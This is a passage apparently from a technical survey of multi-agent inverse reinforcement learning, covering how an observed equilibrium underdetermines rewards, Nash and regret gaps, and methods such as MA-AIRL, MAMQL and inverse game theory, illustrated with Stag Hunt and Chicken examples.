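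| Player 1's strategy | Payoff in original auction | Payoff against weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (true valuation) | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Copy of the original strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |

The inferred valuation performed almost as well against the new rivals as in the original auction. It had the advantage of a correct model of the auction, which supplied all the rows of the payoff table that the demonstrations left blank. The neural network had to learn the whole reward function from the same demonstrations. It did slightly better than copying in the original auction and slightly worse against the new rivals, but the results for copying varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.117) that the order of these two methods could be chance. The neural-network reward clearly did not provide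 the advantage over copying that was the reason for inferring a reward.

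## Why one observed equilibrium fits many games

Fu and colleagues found that one method's rewards for Chicken explained the demonstration perfectly but removed the conflict between the two drivers. Freihaut and Ramponi examined how far this problem extends by studying every reward function that an observed equilibrium allows, regardless of the method used to choose among them.

The feasible reward set of single-agent IRL extends to Markov games. Given a game without its rewards and one observed Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$, the set contains every joint reward $R=(R^1,\dots,R^n)$ under which $\pi^*$ satisfies the inequalities that define a Nash equilibrium. Each inequality compares player $i$'s equilibrium policy with an alternative while the other players keep to $\pi^{-i*}$. If the equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player takes one action for certain in each state, player $i$'s inequalities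 involve only the joint actions in which all the other players take their equilibrium actions. With five players and four actions each, that is 4 of the 1,024 joint actions in a state, and the player's rewards for the other 1,020 can be anything.

### Two inequalities for a Stag Hunt

An observer watches two hunters who both go after the stag. The observation gives one inequality per player:

$$R^1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})\ge R^1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}),\qquad R^2(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})\ge R^2(\text{Stag},\text{Hare}).$$

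Four of the eight payoffs appear in neither inequality. Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of reward functions that satisfy both but describe different games.

| Player 1, player 2 | True Stag Hunt | Stag-only game | Mismatch game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
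| Pure equilibria | both Stag, both Hare | both Stag | both Stag, and both mismatches |

The stag-only game has lost an equilibrium because hunting stag is now better whatever the partner does. An observer who inferred these payoffs would therefore expect a hunter to chase stags even with a partner who only hunts hares. The mismatch game has gained two equilibria, including one in which player 1 hunts the stag and player 2 hunts the hare. Under the true payoffs, both players would get nothing from these choices, and player 2 could gain 3 by hunting the stag instead.

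The new equilibria in the mismatch game depend on ties. When player 1 hunts the stag, player 2 gets 2 from either animal. This tie is unavoidable because the observation requires Stag to be at least as good as Hare for player 2, and the new equilibrium requires Hare to be at least as good as Stag. An observer who assumed strict preferences would therefore rule this game out.

That defence fails if the observer sees the hunters randomise. In the true game's mixed equilibrium, each hunter hunts the stag with probability 1/4, and hunting either animal earns 0.75 on average. Reversing the sign of every payoff changes both averages to −0.75, so the hunters are still indifferent and the observed behaviour is still an equilibrium. But matching now earns −3 or −1 and mismatching earns 0, so the pure equilibria are the two mismatches, without any ties. The observer has seen every combination of actions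 and still can't tell whether the hunters want to coordinate or to avoid each other.

### Why several agents make the ambiguity worse

A single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so the agent's return is the same whichever one the observer sees. If the inferred reward makes the observed action strictly best in every state, the observed policy is the only optimal one under that reward.

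With several agents, it matters which equilibrium the observer sees, since each player gets 3 when both hunt stags and 1 when both hunt hares. Requiring the observed equilibrium to be strict doesn't rule out other equilibria. Suppose the stag-only game is the true one and the observer infers the Stag Hunt payoffs. Both games satisfy the two inequalities strictly, but players trained on the inferred payoffs could still settle on hunting hares. Under the true payoffs, each would then get −1 and could get 0 by switching to Stag.

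The equilibrium selection problem is the question of which equilibrium the players of a game will reach. It arises twice in reward inference. The demonstrators first reach one equilibrium of the true game, which determines what the observer can learn. Agents later trained on the inferred rewards then reach one equilibrium of the inferred game. Starting their training from the demonstrated policies might keep them at the observed equilibrium, but this helps little if the environment has changed and those policies are no longer an equilibrium.

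### The Nash gap as a measure of success

Single-agent theory measures success by a difference in value, comparing what the learned policy earns with what the expert earns. In the Stag Hunt, this would count two hare hunters as a failure, 2 points below the stag hunters, although they are playing an equilibrium of the true game. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use the Nash gap. For learned policies $\hat\pi$ and the true rewards, it is

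$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi)=\max_i\Big[\max_{\pi^i}V^i(\pi^i,\hat\pi^{-i})-V^i(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The Nash gap is zero exactly when $\hat\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium. The two hare hunters have a gap of 0, and a mismatched pair has a gap of 3. The drawback of this measure is that the hare hunters get a perfect score even though they earn a third of what they could.

In a small example by Tang and colleagues, the Nash gap reveals an error that is easy to miss. Two players get 1 each if both choose $a_1$, 2 each if both choose $a_2$, and nothing otherwise. The observer sees both choose $a_1$ and infers a reward of 1 for matching on either action. The inferred game has the same pure equilibria as the true game, but it also has an equilibrium in which both players toss a fair coin, which is not an equilibrium under the true payoffs. Against a player who tosses a coin, $a_2$ truly earns 1 on average and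 tossing a coin earns 0.75, so the Nash gap is 0.25.

The mediator that learned by imitation in the previous section had the opposite fault: obedient agents earned as much as under the expert, but they had reason to disobey. Tang and colleagues define regret as the most that any agent could gain by disobeying, and the regret gap as the learner's regret minus the expert's. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s return when everyone obeys the learner $\sigma$, $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ its return when it alone deviates in some way $\phi$, and $\sigma_E$ the expert. The gain from disobeying the learner then splits into three parts:

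$$\underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)}_{\text{learner against expert, after the deviation}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain from disobeying the expert}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{difference in value}}.$$

Imitating the expert well reduces the difference in value to zero, and the gain from disobeying the expert is at most zero if the expert's recommendations form an equilibrium. The remaining part depends on what the learner recommends in states that only a deviation reaches. With a single agent, regret is the optimal value minus the policy's value, so the optimal value cancels and the regret gap equals the difference in value. With several agents, the two can differ greatly. In the mediator's $H$-step game, the difference in value is 0 but the regret gap is $H-2$.

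Running IRL on the joint behaviour doesn't solve this. In single-agent problems, IRL has an advantage over copying because the learner can practise in the environment and correct errors that would otherwise compound. Tang and colleagues prove that joint IRL and joint copying have the same worst-case bound on the regret gap, proportional to $\varepsilon u H/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the imitation error, $u$ limits how much reward the expert can lose from one wrong step, and $\beta$ is how often the expert visits its least visited state. If the expert never visits some state, $\beta$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

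Later work confirmed that the missing states are the obstacle. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, proved that for any learner restricted to a fixed set of demonstrations, there is a two-player zero-sum game in which its Nash gap stays constant even with infinite data and known transitions. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the same kind of game. A learner can still succeed by asking the expert questions during training. The number of questions in Freihaut and colleagues' guarantee grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$ for a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$, so halving the gap multiplies the number by 256. If the learner also has a subroutine that computes best responses, halving the gap multiplies it by 16.

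All these learners copy policies. An observer who knew the true rewards could work out good responses in the unvisited states instead of asking for them, so reward inference might do better than copying.

### How large the loss can be

Freihaut and Ramponi's Proposition 3.4 limits that hope. It states that in some games, even an observer who knows the transitions and the observed equilibrium exactly can pick a non-constant feasible reward, train players to an equilibrium under it, and get policies with a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. The discounted sum of bounded rewards is at most a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this is the largest possible loss, up to constant factors.

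The proof uses a game with four states. In the starting state $s_0$, two players each choose $a_1$ or $a_2$. Their choices send them to $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$, where they stay forever and both receive the same reward at every step.

| Choices in $s_0$ | Next state | True reward now | True reward per later step | Inferred reward now | Inferred reward per later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_1$ | $s_1$ | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
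| $a_1, a_2$ | $s_2$ | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| $a_2, a_1$ | $s_2$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| $a_2, a_2$ | $s_3$ | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

Take $\gamma=0.9$, so that 1 per later step is worth 9 in total. The argument then runs as follows.

1. In the true game, matching on $a_1$ gives the players 12 and 11, matching on $a_2$ gives them 11 and 12, and a mismatch gives both 0. The pure equilibria are the two matches.
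2. The observer sees both players choose $a_1$. Under the inferred reward this gives each of them 11, and a player who switched would also get 11. Nobody gains by deviating, so the inferred reward is feasible.
3. If player 1 chooses $a_1$ and player 2 chooses $a_2$, they get 8 and 11 under the inferred reward. Player 1 would fall to −11 by switching and player 2 would stay at 11, so this mismatch is an equilibrium. By symmetry the other mismatch is one too, while matching on $a_2$ no longer is.
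4. Players trained on the inferred reward may therefore end up mismatched. In the true game both then earn 0 for ever, although one of them could earn 11 or 12 by switching.

For general $\gamma$, the Nash gaps of the two mismatches are $2+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $3+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If training is equally likely to end at each of the three pure equilibria of the inferred game, the expected gap is at least $2/(3(1-\gamma))$. This lower bound is 6.7 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 67 for $\gamma=0.99$.

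The harmful equilibria again require exact ties, but a loss of this order can occur without them. Suppose the two hunters play the stag-only game at every step forever, and the observer infers the Stag Hunt from watching them. Hunters trained on the inferred game who settle on hares lose 1 per step compared with switching to Stag, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

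As worded, the proposition covers any algorithm that returns a non-constant feasible reward, but the proof only constructs one bad reward, and an algorithm can avoid such rewards. For a pure equilibrium, it could give each player a reward of 1 for taking the action observed in the current state and 0 for any other action. This reward is feasible and non-constant, and the observed policies are its only equilibrium, so training on it recovers them. The result is better read as a statement about the feasible set, which contains very harmful rewards that the observation cannot rule out.

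Freihaut and Ramponi suggest, as future work, an algorithm that infers rewards under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. The reward just described meets that requirement, but it only restates the observed behaviour, so it would predict that a stag hunter keeps hunting stags even with a partner who never does.

### What happened in simulation

To test whether bad rewards arise in practice, Freihaut and Ramponi simulated the four-state game 10,000 times. Each time they computed an equilibrium for $s_0$, picked a reward that made it feasible, listed the equilibria under that reward, chose one at random and measured its Nash gap in the true game. The inferred games contained new equilibria, and players who adopted them could gain by deviating in the true game. How often this happens depends on how the algorithm picks from the feasible set. When the observed equilibrium is pure, mismatched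 equilibria in this game require exact ties. Payoffs drawn at random would almost never produce such ties, but a solver that stops at the edge of the feasible set easily could.

A second experiment was more encouraging. Two agents had to cross a 3-by-3 grid to their own goals, and the experiment compared rewards inferred from one pure equilibrium with a copy of the agents' behaviour. In the original grid, copying did better at first. The copied policy still performed reasonably when upward moves from some squares failed half the time. The inferred rewards did better when an obstacle blocked the middle of the grid, because the copied policy never got agent 1 to its goal and so had the largest possible Nash gap.

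So one equilibrium can be enough for useful transfer. But two choices in the method helped. It selected a feasible reward that made deviations as disadvantageous as possible, and the optimisation problem, as Freihaut and Ramponi write it, is limited to rewards that depend only on the state. In a grid where each agent mainly wants to reach a particular square, that restriction removes many unknowns without excluding the true reward. Rewards of this kind could not represent the one-shot Stag Hunt, because the whole game takes place in one state.

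### Requiring every equilibrium

The repair that Freihaut and Ramponi propose is a stricter feasible set, containing only the rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. (They print the condition with a strict inequality, which no reward can satisfy when a player "deviates" to its own equilibrium policy, so it has to allow equality.)

Observing more than one equilibrium works well in the Stag Hunt. Let $x$ be player 1's advantage from choosing Stag over Hare when the partner hunts the stag, and $y$ the advantage from choosing Hare over Stag when the partner hunts the hare. Seeing both players hunt the stag shows that $x\ge0$, and seeing both hunt the hare in another population would show that $y\ge0$. The observer would then know that player 1 prefers to match the partner, but not how reliable the partner has to be before Stag is worthwhile, because the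 threshold $y/(x+y)$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the mixed equilibrium, the partner hunts the stag a quarter of the time and player 1 is indifferent, so $x=3y$ and the threshold is 1/4. Only the scale of the advantages then remains unknown, apart from the degenerate case where both are zero.

The stricter set also excludes the harmful reward in the four-state game, because matching on $a_2$ stops being an equilibrium under that reward. But rewards in the set can still introduce new equilibria. The stag-only game has a single equilibrium, so requiring a reward to preserve all of its equilibria is no stricter than requiring it to preserve the observed one. The ordinary Stag Hunt therefore remains in the set, even though it has an extra equilibrium in which both players hunt hares.

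The greater difficulty is finding all the equilibria. Observing a group that has settled on one convention gives no evidence about the others. If everyone drives on the left, traffic data can't show that driving on the right would also be an equilibrium. The observer can't compute the missing equilibria either, because that requires the true rewards, which the observer is trying to infer. Even when the rewards are known, no known algorithm efficiently finds one Nash equilibrium in general, let alone all of them. Freihaut and Ramponi accept that their definition doesn't make the problem tractable, and turn to players who choose noisily instead.

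## Methods that assume a particular equilibrium

Any method that infers several agents' rewards has to define what makes their joint behaviour optimal, and this definition affects which rewards can explain an observation. Suppose two players of the Stag Hunt both hunt hares, when the true payoffs are 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. These payoffs explain the behaviour if each player is only best responding to the other. They don't if a common authority directs both players to maximise their total reward, because hunting the stag together would give 6 in total instead of 2. An observer who assumed such an authority would wrongly conclude that the players prefer hares.

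*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) argues that the observer must know the solution concept in advance because the players' actions don't reveal it. Most methods therefore fix one concept from the start.

### A shared controller

The simplest choice is to treat all the agents as parts of one decision-maker. In their work on traffic signals, Natarajan and colleagues assumed a controller that maximises a weighted sum of the signals' rewards, so "optimal" keeps its single-agent meaning. They used the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Let $\theta$ be the weighted sum of rewards minus its long-run average, and let $a_1$ be the joint action that the controller takes. The feasible rewards are those for which

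$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-P_{a_1})^{-1}\theta\ge0\quad\text{for every other joint action }a.$$

This is Ng and Russell's condition without the discount factor. Because the matrix $I-P_{a_1}$ has no inverse, the researchers multiplied $P_{a_1}$ by $1-\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$, which has the same effect on the formula as a discount factor.

From the feasible rewards, the algorithm picks one that makes the observed joint action beat the second-best by as much as possible, summed over states, with a penalty for large rewards. If all signals have equal weight, this is a linear or quadratic program, depending on the penalty. The observer needs the weights and the transition probabilities, but can estimate the transition probabilities from the demonstrations.

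A single controller has no equilibrium selection problem, since all its optimal policies give the same total reward. But the condition involves only the sum of the agents' rewards, so it can't determine how that sum is divided among them. Adding 5 to one signal's reward in some state and subtracting 5 from another's would leave the sum unchanged. Natarajan and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving each signal its own states and solving a separate problem for it.

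The experiment used about 15,000 state-action pairs per signal. The learned policy agreed with the demonstrations in more states as the number of examples grew to about 8,000, but agreement fell beyond that point. The researchers attribute the fall to the learner improving on the hand-written rules it had observed. If so, the rules were not optimal for the inferred rewards, and the method worked even though its central assumption was false.

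### Zero-sum play and five other concepts

The soccer comparison by Lin, Beling and Cogill used a Bayesian method for zero-sum games, in which the observer has only one reward function to infer. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, and one player's policy from one equilibrium is still optimal against the other player's policy from another. Players trained on the inferred reward therefore can't do worse by following different equilibria, as they can in the Stag Hunt.

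Other games lack this property, which makes the Bayesian approach harder to apply. A Bayesian observer needs to know how probable the observed behaviour is under each candidate reward. If a game has more than one Nash equilibrium, that probability depends on how likely the players are to reach each one, which the rewards don't determine. Lin and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with five narrower concepts, each of which they take to have a unique solution. A policy then has probability 1 if it satisfies the chosen concept under the candidate rewards, and 0 otherwise.

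The Stag Hunt shows how much these concepts add. In the last two columns of the table, I answer whether each behaviour satisfies the concept under the true payoffs.

| Concept | Requirement | Both hunt stags | Both hunt hares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | Highest total reward of any joint action | Yes | No |
| Coordination equilibrium | Nash equilibrium that gives each player their highest possible reward | Yes | No |
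| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash equilibrium in which no player loses if the other changes action | No | No |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Highest total reward of any correlated equilibrium | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Highest total reward of any Nash equilibrium | Yes | No |

An observer who sees two hare hunters and assumes one of the first three concepts has to reject the true payoffs. Under the two utilitarian equilibria, the true payoffs are still feasible but the method steers away from them. No linear condition is known that guarantees the observed equilibrium has the highest total, so Lin and colleagues require only a correlated or Nash equilibrium and then maximise

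$$\sum_s\Big[V(s)-\lambda\big(y(s)-V(s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the players' total value, and $y(s)$ is an upper bound on the total they could get by choosing any joint action once and then returning to the observed behaviour. Shrinking the difference favours rewards under which the observed behaviour is nearly the best possible for the group. The first term is needed because rewards of zero would also remove the difference.

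Lin and colleagues state that the three utilitarian concepts always exist and are unique, and that the other two are unique when they exist. Strictly, only the values are unique. If two drivers each earn 1 for keeping to the same side of the road, keeping left and keeping right both satisfy every concept in the table except the adversarial one. An observer who sees everyone keep left can infer the correct rewards, but drivers trained on those rewards may still keep right.

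The researchers tested four of the methods on two small grid games in which two agents walk home and earn a reward of 1 on arrival. The table gives the error in the rewards inferred for the first game, after the rewards were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The decentralised method assumes a Nash equilibrium and infers one player's reward at a time.

| Concept the agents followed | Method for that concept | Single-agent IRL | Decentralised method |
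|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

Behaviour alone can't give an error of zero, because many rewards fit any one equilibrium. The observer also knew which equilibrium concept the agents followed and made useful assumptions about the rewards, such as that most are zero. The results therefore show how well the methods work when this knowledge is correct, but not how well they work when the observer picks the wrong concept.

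### Regret and maximum entropy

Waugh and colleagues assume less about the players. Their method allows the observed behaviour to depart from an exact equilibrium, and it predicts behaviour without choosing one equilibrium over another.

The players' utilities are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and petrol, with unknown weights $w$. A deviation is a rule such as "whenever the traffic device recommends route A, take route B". Its regret is how much the player would gain on average by following it. The regret is therefore the average change in each feature, weighted by $w$ and summed. The observer can compute these average changes from the data without knowing $w$.

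The predicted behaviour $\hat\sigma$ must be strongly rational, so its largest regret can't exceed that of the observed behaviour $\tilde\sigma$ for any weights. This looks like infinitely many conditions. Waugh and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a finite set of linear ones:

$$\hat\sigma^{\top}R^{f}=\sum_{f'}\eta^{f}_{f'}\,\tilde\sigma^{\top}R^{f'},\qquad \eta^{f}_{f'}\ge0,\qquad \sum_{f'}\eta^{f}_{f'}=1.$$

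The left side is the list of feature changes that deviation $f$ would cause under the predicted behaviour. This list must be a weighted average of the lists for the observed behaviour. Many distributions usually satisfy these constraints, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random. This choice minimises the worst-case log loss over all strongly rational behaviour.

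Solving the problem directly would need a variable for each joint outcome. The dual problem instead has a vector $\lambda^f$ of utility weights for each deviation, and the prediction takes the form

$$\hat\sigma(a)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_f r^{f}(a)^{\top}\lambda^{f}\Big),$$

where $r^f(a)$ is the feature change that $f$ causes in outcome $a$. Outcomes with high regret are therefore unlikely. The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

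1. Compute the probability of each outcome under the current weights.
2. For each deviation, compare its predicted feature changes with those of the observed deviation that has the most regret under the current weights.
3. Multiply each weight by an exponential of the difference, and rescale the weights so that their total stays within a fixed limit.

An average of the resulting vectors serves as the estimate of the players' utilities.

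The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of players. To estimate every regret to within $\epsilon\Delta\lVert w\rVert_1$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible feature change, the observer needs at most

$$\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\Phi|K}{\delta}$$

observations, with $|\Phi|$ deviations and $K$ features. In the rush-hour game, seven drivers with twelve possible switches each give 84 deviations, and there are four features. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 1,900 observations. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of joint outcomes to 65,536 but raise the bound by only about 30. Computing the probabilities still takes time proportional to the number of outcomes, unless the game has a structure that allows a shortcut.

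In the experiment, the method's predictions were close to their best after 16 observations. Directly estimating the frequency of each outcome required about 10,000 observations to outperform the method.

When a game has several equilibria, maximum entropy can spread the prediction over all of them. In the two-driver example, suppose the only feature is whether the drivers are on the same side, and the observer sees both keep left every time. Switching from left to right would lower the feature by 1, and switching from right to left would change nothing, because nobody is ever on the right. The predicted changes must therefore lie between −1 and 0. If each driver chooses a side by tossing a coin, every switch changes the feature by 0 on average, which satisfies this constraint, and no distribution is more random. The method therefore predicts a mismatch half the time and infers a utility weight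 of zero for matching.

Adding a second feature, which records whether a driver is on the left, reverses the result. The observed feature changes are now (−1, −1) for leaving the left and (0, 0) for leaving the right. The only distribution that satisfies the constraints is the one in which both drivers always keep left. The observer's choice of features therefore determines whether the method ignores the convention or reproduces it exactly.

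### Noisy responses and adversarial training

The methods above need small games or a short list of features. MA-AIRL, from *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handles continuous states and unknown dynamics with neural networks. It also replaces the Nash equilibrium with the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), which lets agents make mistakes.

For a one-shot game, the definition imagines the players revising their actions in turn. Each player sees the others' current actions and picks a new one by the Boltzmann rule:

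$$P(a^i\mid a^{-i})\propto e^{\beta R^i(a^i,a^{-i})}.$$

After many rounds, the probabilities of the joint actions settle to a fixed distribution, the LSBRE. In games with more than one time step, the same process runs at each step, from the last to the first, with the value of future play added to the reward.

In the Stag Hunt with $\beta=1$, a hunter whose partner hunts the stag picks Stag 95% of the time, and one whose partner hunts the hare picks Hare 73% of the time. Because both hunters have the same payoffs, the probability of each joint action is proportional to the exponential of its payoff. Both hunt stags 81% of the time, both hunt hares 11% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 4% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, the hunters would randomise independently. If each still picked Stag 85% of the time, they would mismatch about 26% of the time instead of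 8%.

The Stag Hunt has three Nash equilibria but only one LSBRE for a given $\beta$, so the definition removes the selection problem. It does so by assuming that players drift between conventions, which a real group may not do. Suppose a group has settled on hares and almost never hunts stags. The true payoffs can't produce this pattern as an LSBRE, because at every positive $\beta$ they make hunting stags together more common than hunting hares together. To fit the pattern, the inferred rewards would have to make Hare's advantage against a hare hunter larger than Stag's advantage against a stag hunter, but under the true payoffs it is a third as large.

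Maximum likelihood would be the natural way to fit the rewards, but the joint probabilities usually have no closed formula. Yu, Song and Ermon use the pseudolikelihood instead, which multiplies together each agent's probability of acting as it did given what the others did:

$$\prod_i \pi^i(a^i\mid a^{-i},s).$$

They prove that with enough independent demonstrations, maximising this product gives the same answer as maximising the joint likelihood. The practical algorithm approximates it by training two networks per agent against each other. One is a policy $q$, and the other is a discriminator that estimates whether an action came from the demonstrations or from the policy:

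$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+q(a^i\mid s)}.$$

The policy learns to fool the discriminator until the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's behavior from the demonstrations and outputs 1/2 everywhere. Even then, $f$ still contains information about which actions are better. To remove the effect of shaping, the method splits $f$ into a reward estimate and a shaping term, and keeps only the reward estimate.

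The earlier MA-GAIL method, from *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), trains the same kind of pair without this structure. It assumes a Nash equilibrium and is meant to reproduce whichever one it observes. The paper gives multiple equilibria as one reason earlier imitation methods failed with several agents. However, once MA-GAIL's discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, it provides no reward that can be used in a different game.

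Yu, Song and Ermon compared the two methods using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In the navigation task, three agents had to reach three landmarks, and in the communication task, a speaker had to guide a listener to the correct landmark.

| | Navigation return | Communication return |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random policies | −391.3 | −125.8 |

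MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL both imitated the experts well, but they differed more in how well they recovered the rewards. In a version of Keep-Away, the correlation between inferred and true rewards averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variance in the true rewards unexplained. In the navigation task, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and fell as training continued, as the theory predicts.

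These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since MAMQL, the 2025 method of Haynam and colleagues, and the later MA-UITD both beat MA-AIRL in the comparisons described earlier. MAMQL assumes that each agent follows the Boltzmann rule against the average of the others' policies, and it has no discriminator. For each agent, it minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi(\bar R(s,a^i))\big],\qquad \phi(x)=x-\tfrac{x^2}{4},$$

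where $\bar R$ is the averaged reward implied by the learned action values. The second term raises the reward of the actions that the experts chose, while the first keeps the value of the starting states low, so that the rewards of other actions don't rise as well.

Averaging loses information about the rewards if the demonstrations mix several equilibria in the same state. Suppose half the pairs of drivers keep left and half keep right. Each driver's average policy is then an even split, and against that policy keeping left and keeping right are equally good. The averaged values therefore don't show that the drivers want to match, even though every pair did.

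### Payoffs chosen against a challenger

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, turn the search for payoffs into a game of its own. Let $x$ be the observed strategies and let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the payoffs. One side, the stabiliser, picks $\theta$ to make the observed strategies look rational. The other, the destabiliser, picks a deviation $y_i$ for each player to show that they aren't:

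$$\min_{\theta}\max_{y}\sum_i\big[u_i(y_i,x_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x;\theta)\big].$$

The sum is the players' total gain from deviating one at a time. If its minimum is zero, the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium under the chosen payoffs. The algorithm takes small gradient steps for both sides and averages the parameters it has tried.

In the game of Chicken, suppose the only unknown is the penalty $c$ for a crash, whose true value is 10. The observer sees each driver go straight 10% of the time. Against such a driver, going straight earns $0.9-0.1c$ on average and swerving earns −0.1. If the stabiliser guesses $c=5$, the destabiliser can have each driver always go straight and gain 0.45, for a total of 0.9. The stabiliser raises $c$ to reduce this gain. If the guess is $c=20$, the destabiliser has each driver always swerve, for a total gain of 0.2, and the stabiliser lowers $c$. The gain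 is zero only at $c=10$, where going straight and swerving earn the same.

If the observer instead sees player 1 swerve and player 2 go straight, neither player can gain by switching actions for any $c$ of at least 1, so the algorithm can stop at any of these values. It finds payoffs consistent with the observed equilibrium, but whether they are the true payoffs depends on which equilibrium the players reached.

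In the simpler version of the method, the observer must be able to compute every player's payoff, and its gradient, for any strategies and any $\theta$. For Markov games, the method needs a simulator that supplies rewards, transition probabilities and their gradients along sampled trajectories. Each player's gain from deviating must also be a convex function of $\theta$, as it is when rewards are weighted sums of known features.

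Under these conditions the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but that doesn't guarantee that it is practical. For one-shot games, the number of steps needed to bring the gain below $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 4. For Markov games, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 1,024.

Goktas and colleagues tested the algorithm on several types of simulated market, with 500 examples of each. In three of these types, buyers with limited budgets traded goods, and the observer inferred either just the budgets or both the budgets and how much each buyer valued each good.

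| Buyers' utilities | True parameters recovered, budgets only | True parameters recovered, budgets and values | Remaining gain, budgets and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 100% | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Leontief | 36.8% | 1% | 0.1949 |

In the linear markets with unknown values, the algorithm nearly always found parameters that explained the behaviour, but rarely the true ones, because other parameters could explain it too. The gradient steps themselves worked less well for Leontief utilities, which depend on the scarcest good in a bundle and so aren't differentiable. The algorithm recovered the true parameters best in markets with a unique equilibrium.

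In markets where budgets and values were both unknown, the algorithm found payoffs that approximately explained the behaviour more than 80% of the time.

The researchers also applied a version of the method to the Spanish electricity market. They had hourly prices and total demand but no record of anyone's strategy, so the algorithm had to infer payoffs and equilibrium policies together. Its price forecasts had half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. Going by the paper's description of the data, though, the training and test periods overlap by a year for both methods, which weakens the comparison as evidence about forecasting.

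### Why explaining play can be easier than predicting it

The inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time when the observer knows the players' strategies, even though computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. Computing an equilibrium requires finding strategies that are all best responses to each other, and each player's expected payoff involves products of several players' unknown probabilities. When the strategies are known, so are these probabilities, and the equilibrium conditions become linear inequalities in the payoffs, which a linear program can solve.

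Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015), in *Inverse Game Theory*, showed where this advantage ends. They studied games with many players whose utilities depend on a few parameters, such as congestion games, in which costs depend on how many players use each road, and graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours in a network. An observer who knows the structure of the game and sees a correlated equilibrium can find, in polynomial time, utilities that explain it. In the rush-hour game, the conditions on these utilities would be 84 inequalities on four weights.

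The problem becomes NP-hard in general if the observer also has to infer the game's structure, such as which players are connected in a graphical game. NP-hard problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Seven players can form about two million networks, and the observer must choose one before using the linear program.

Neither result depends on how many equilibria the game has. The algorithm checks only the observed equilibrium, so the utilities it returns may produce other equilibria that the true game lacks. The advantage over prediction disappears when the observer sees only part of the behaviour, as in the electricity market. The algorithm must then find an equilibrium as well as the payoffs, and Goktas and colleagues guarantee only that it approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement.

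### Inverse dynamic games

For robots and vehicles, which move continuously, researchers often instead use conditions on the derivatives of each player's cost. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a whole sequence of controls at the start, and no player could do better with another sequence while the others keep theirs. If the costs and dynamics are smooth, the derivative of each player's cost with respect to each of its own controls must therefore be zero. With constraints such as speed limits, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace this zero-derivative condition.

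To predict a trajectory, one fixes the costs and solves these equations for the controls. To infer the costs, one inserts the observed controls and solves for the unknown weights. Suppose a robot starts at position 0 and follows a second robot, which is at position 2 after one step and at 6 after two. The follower's cost at each step is the square of its own movement plus $w$ times the square of its distance from the other robot. It moves by $u_1$ and then by $u_2$, so its total cost is

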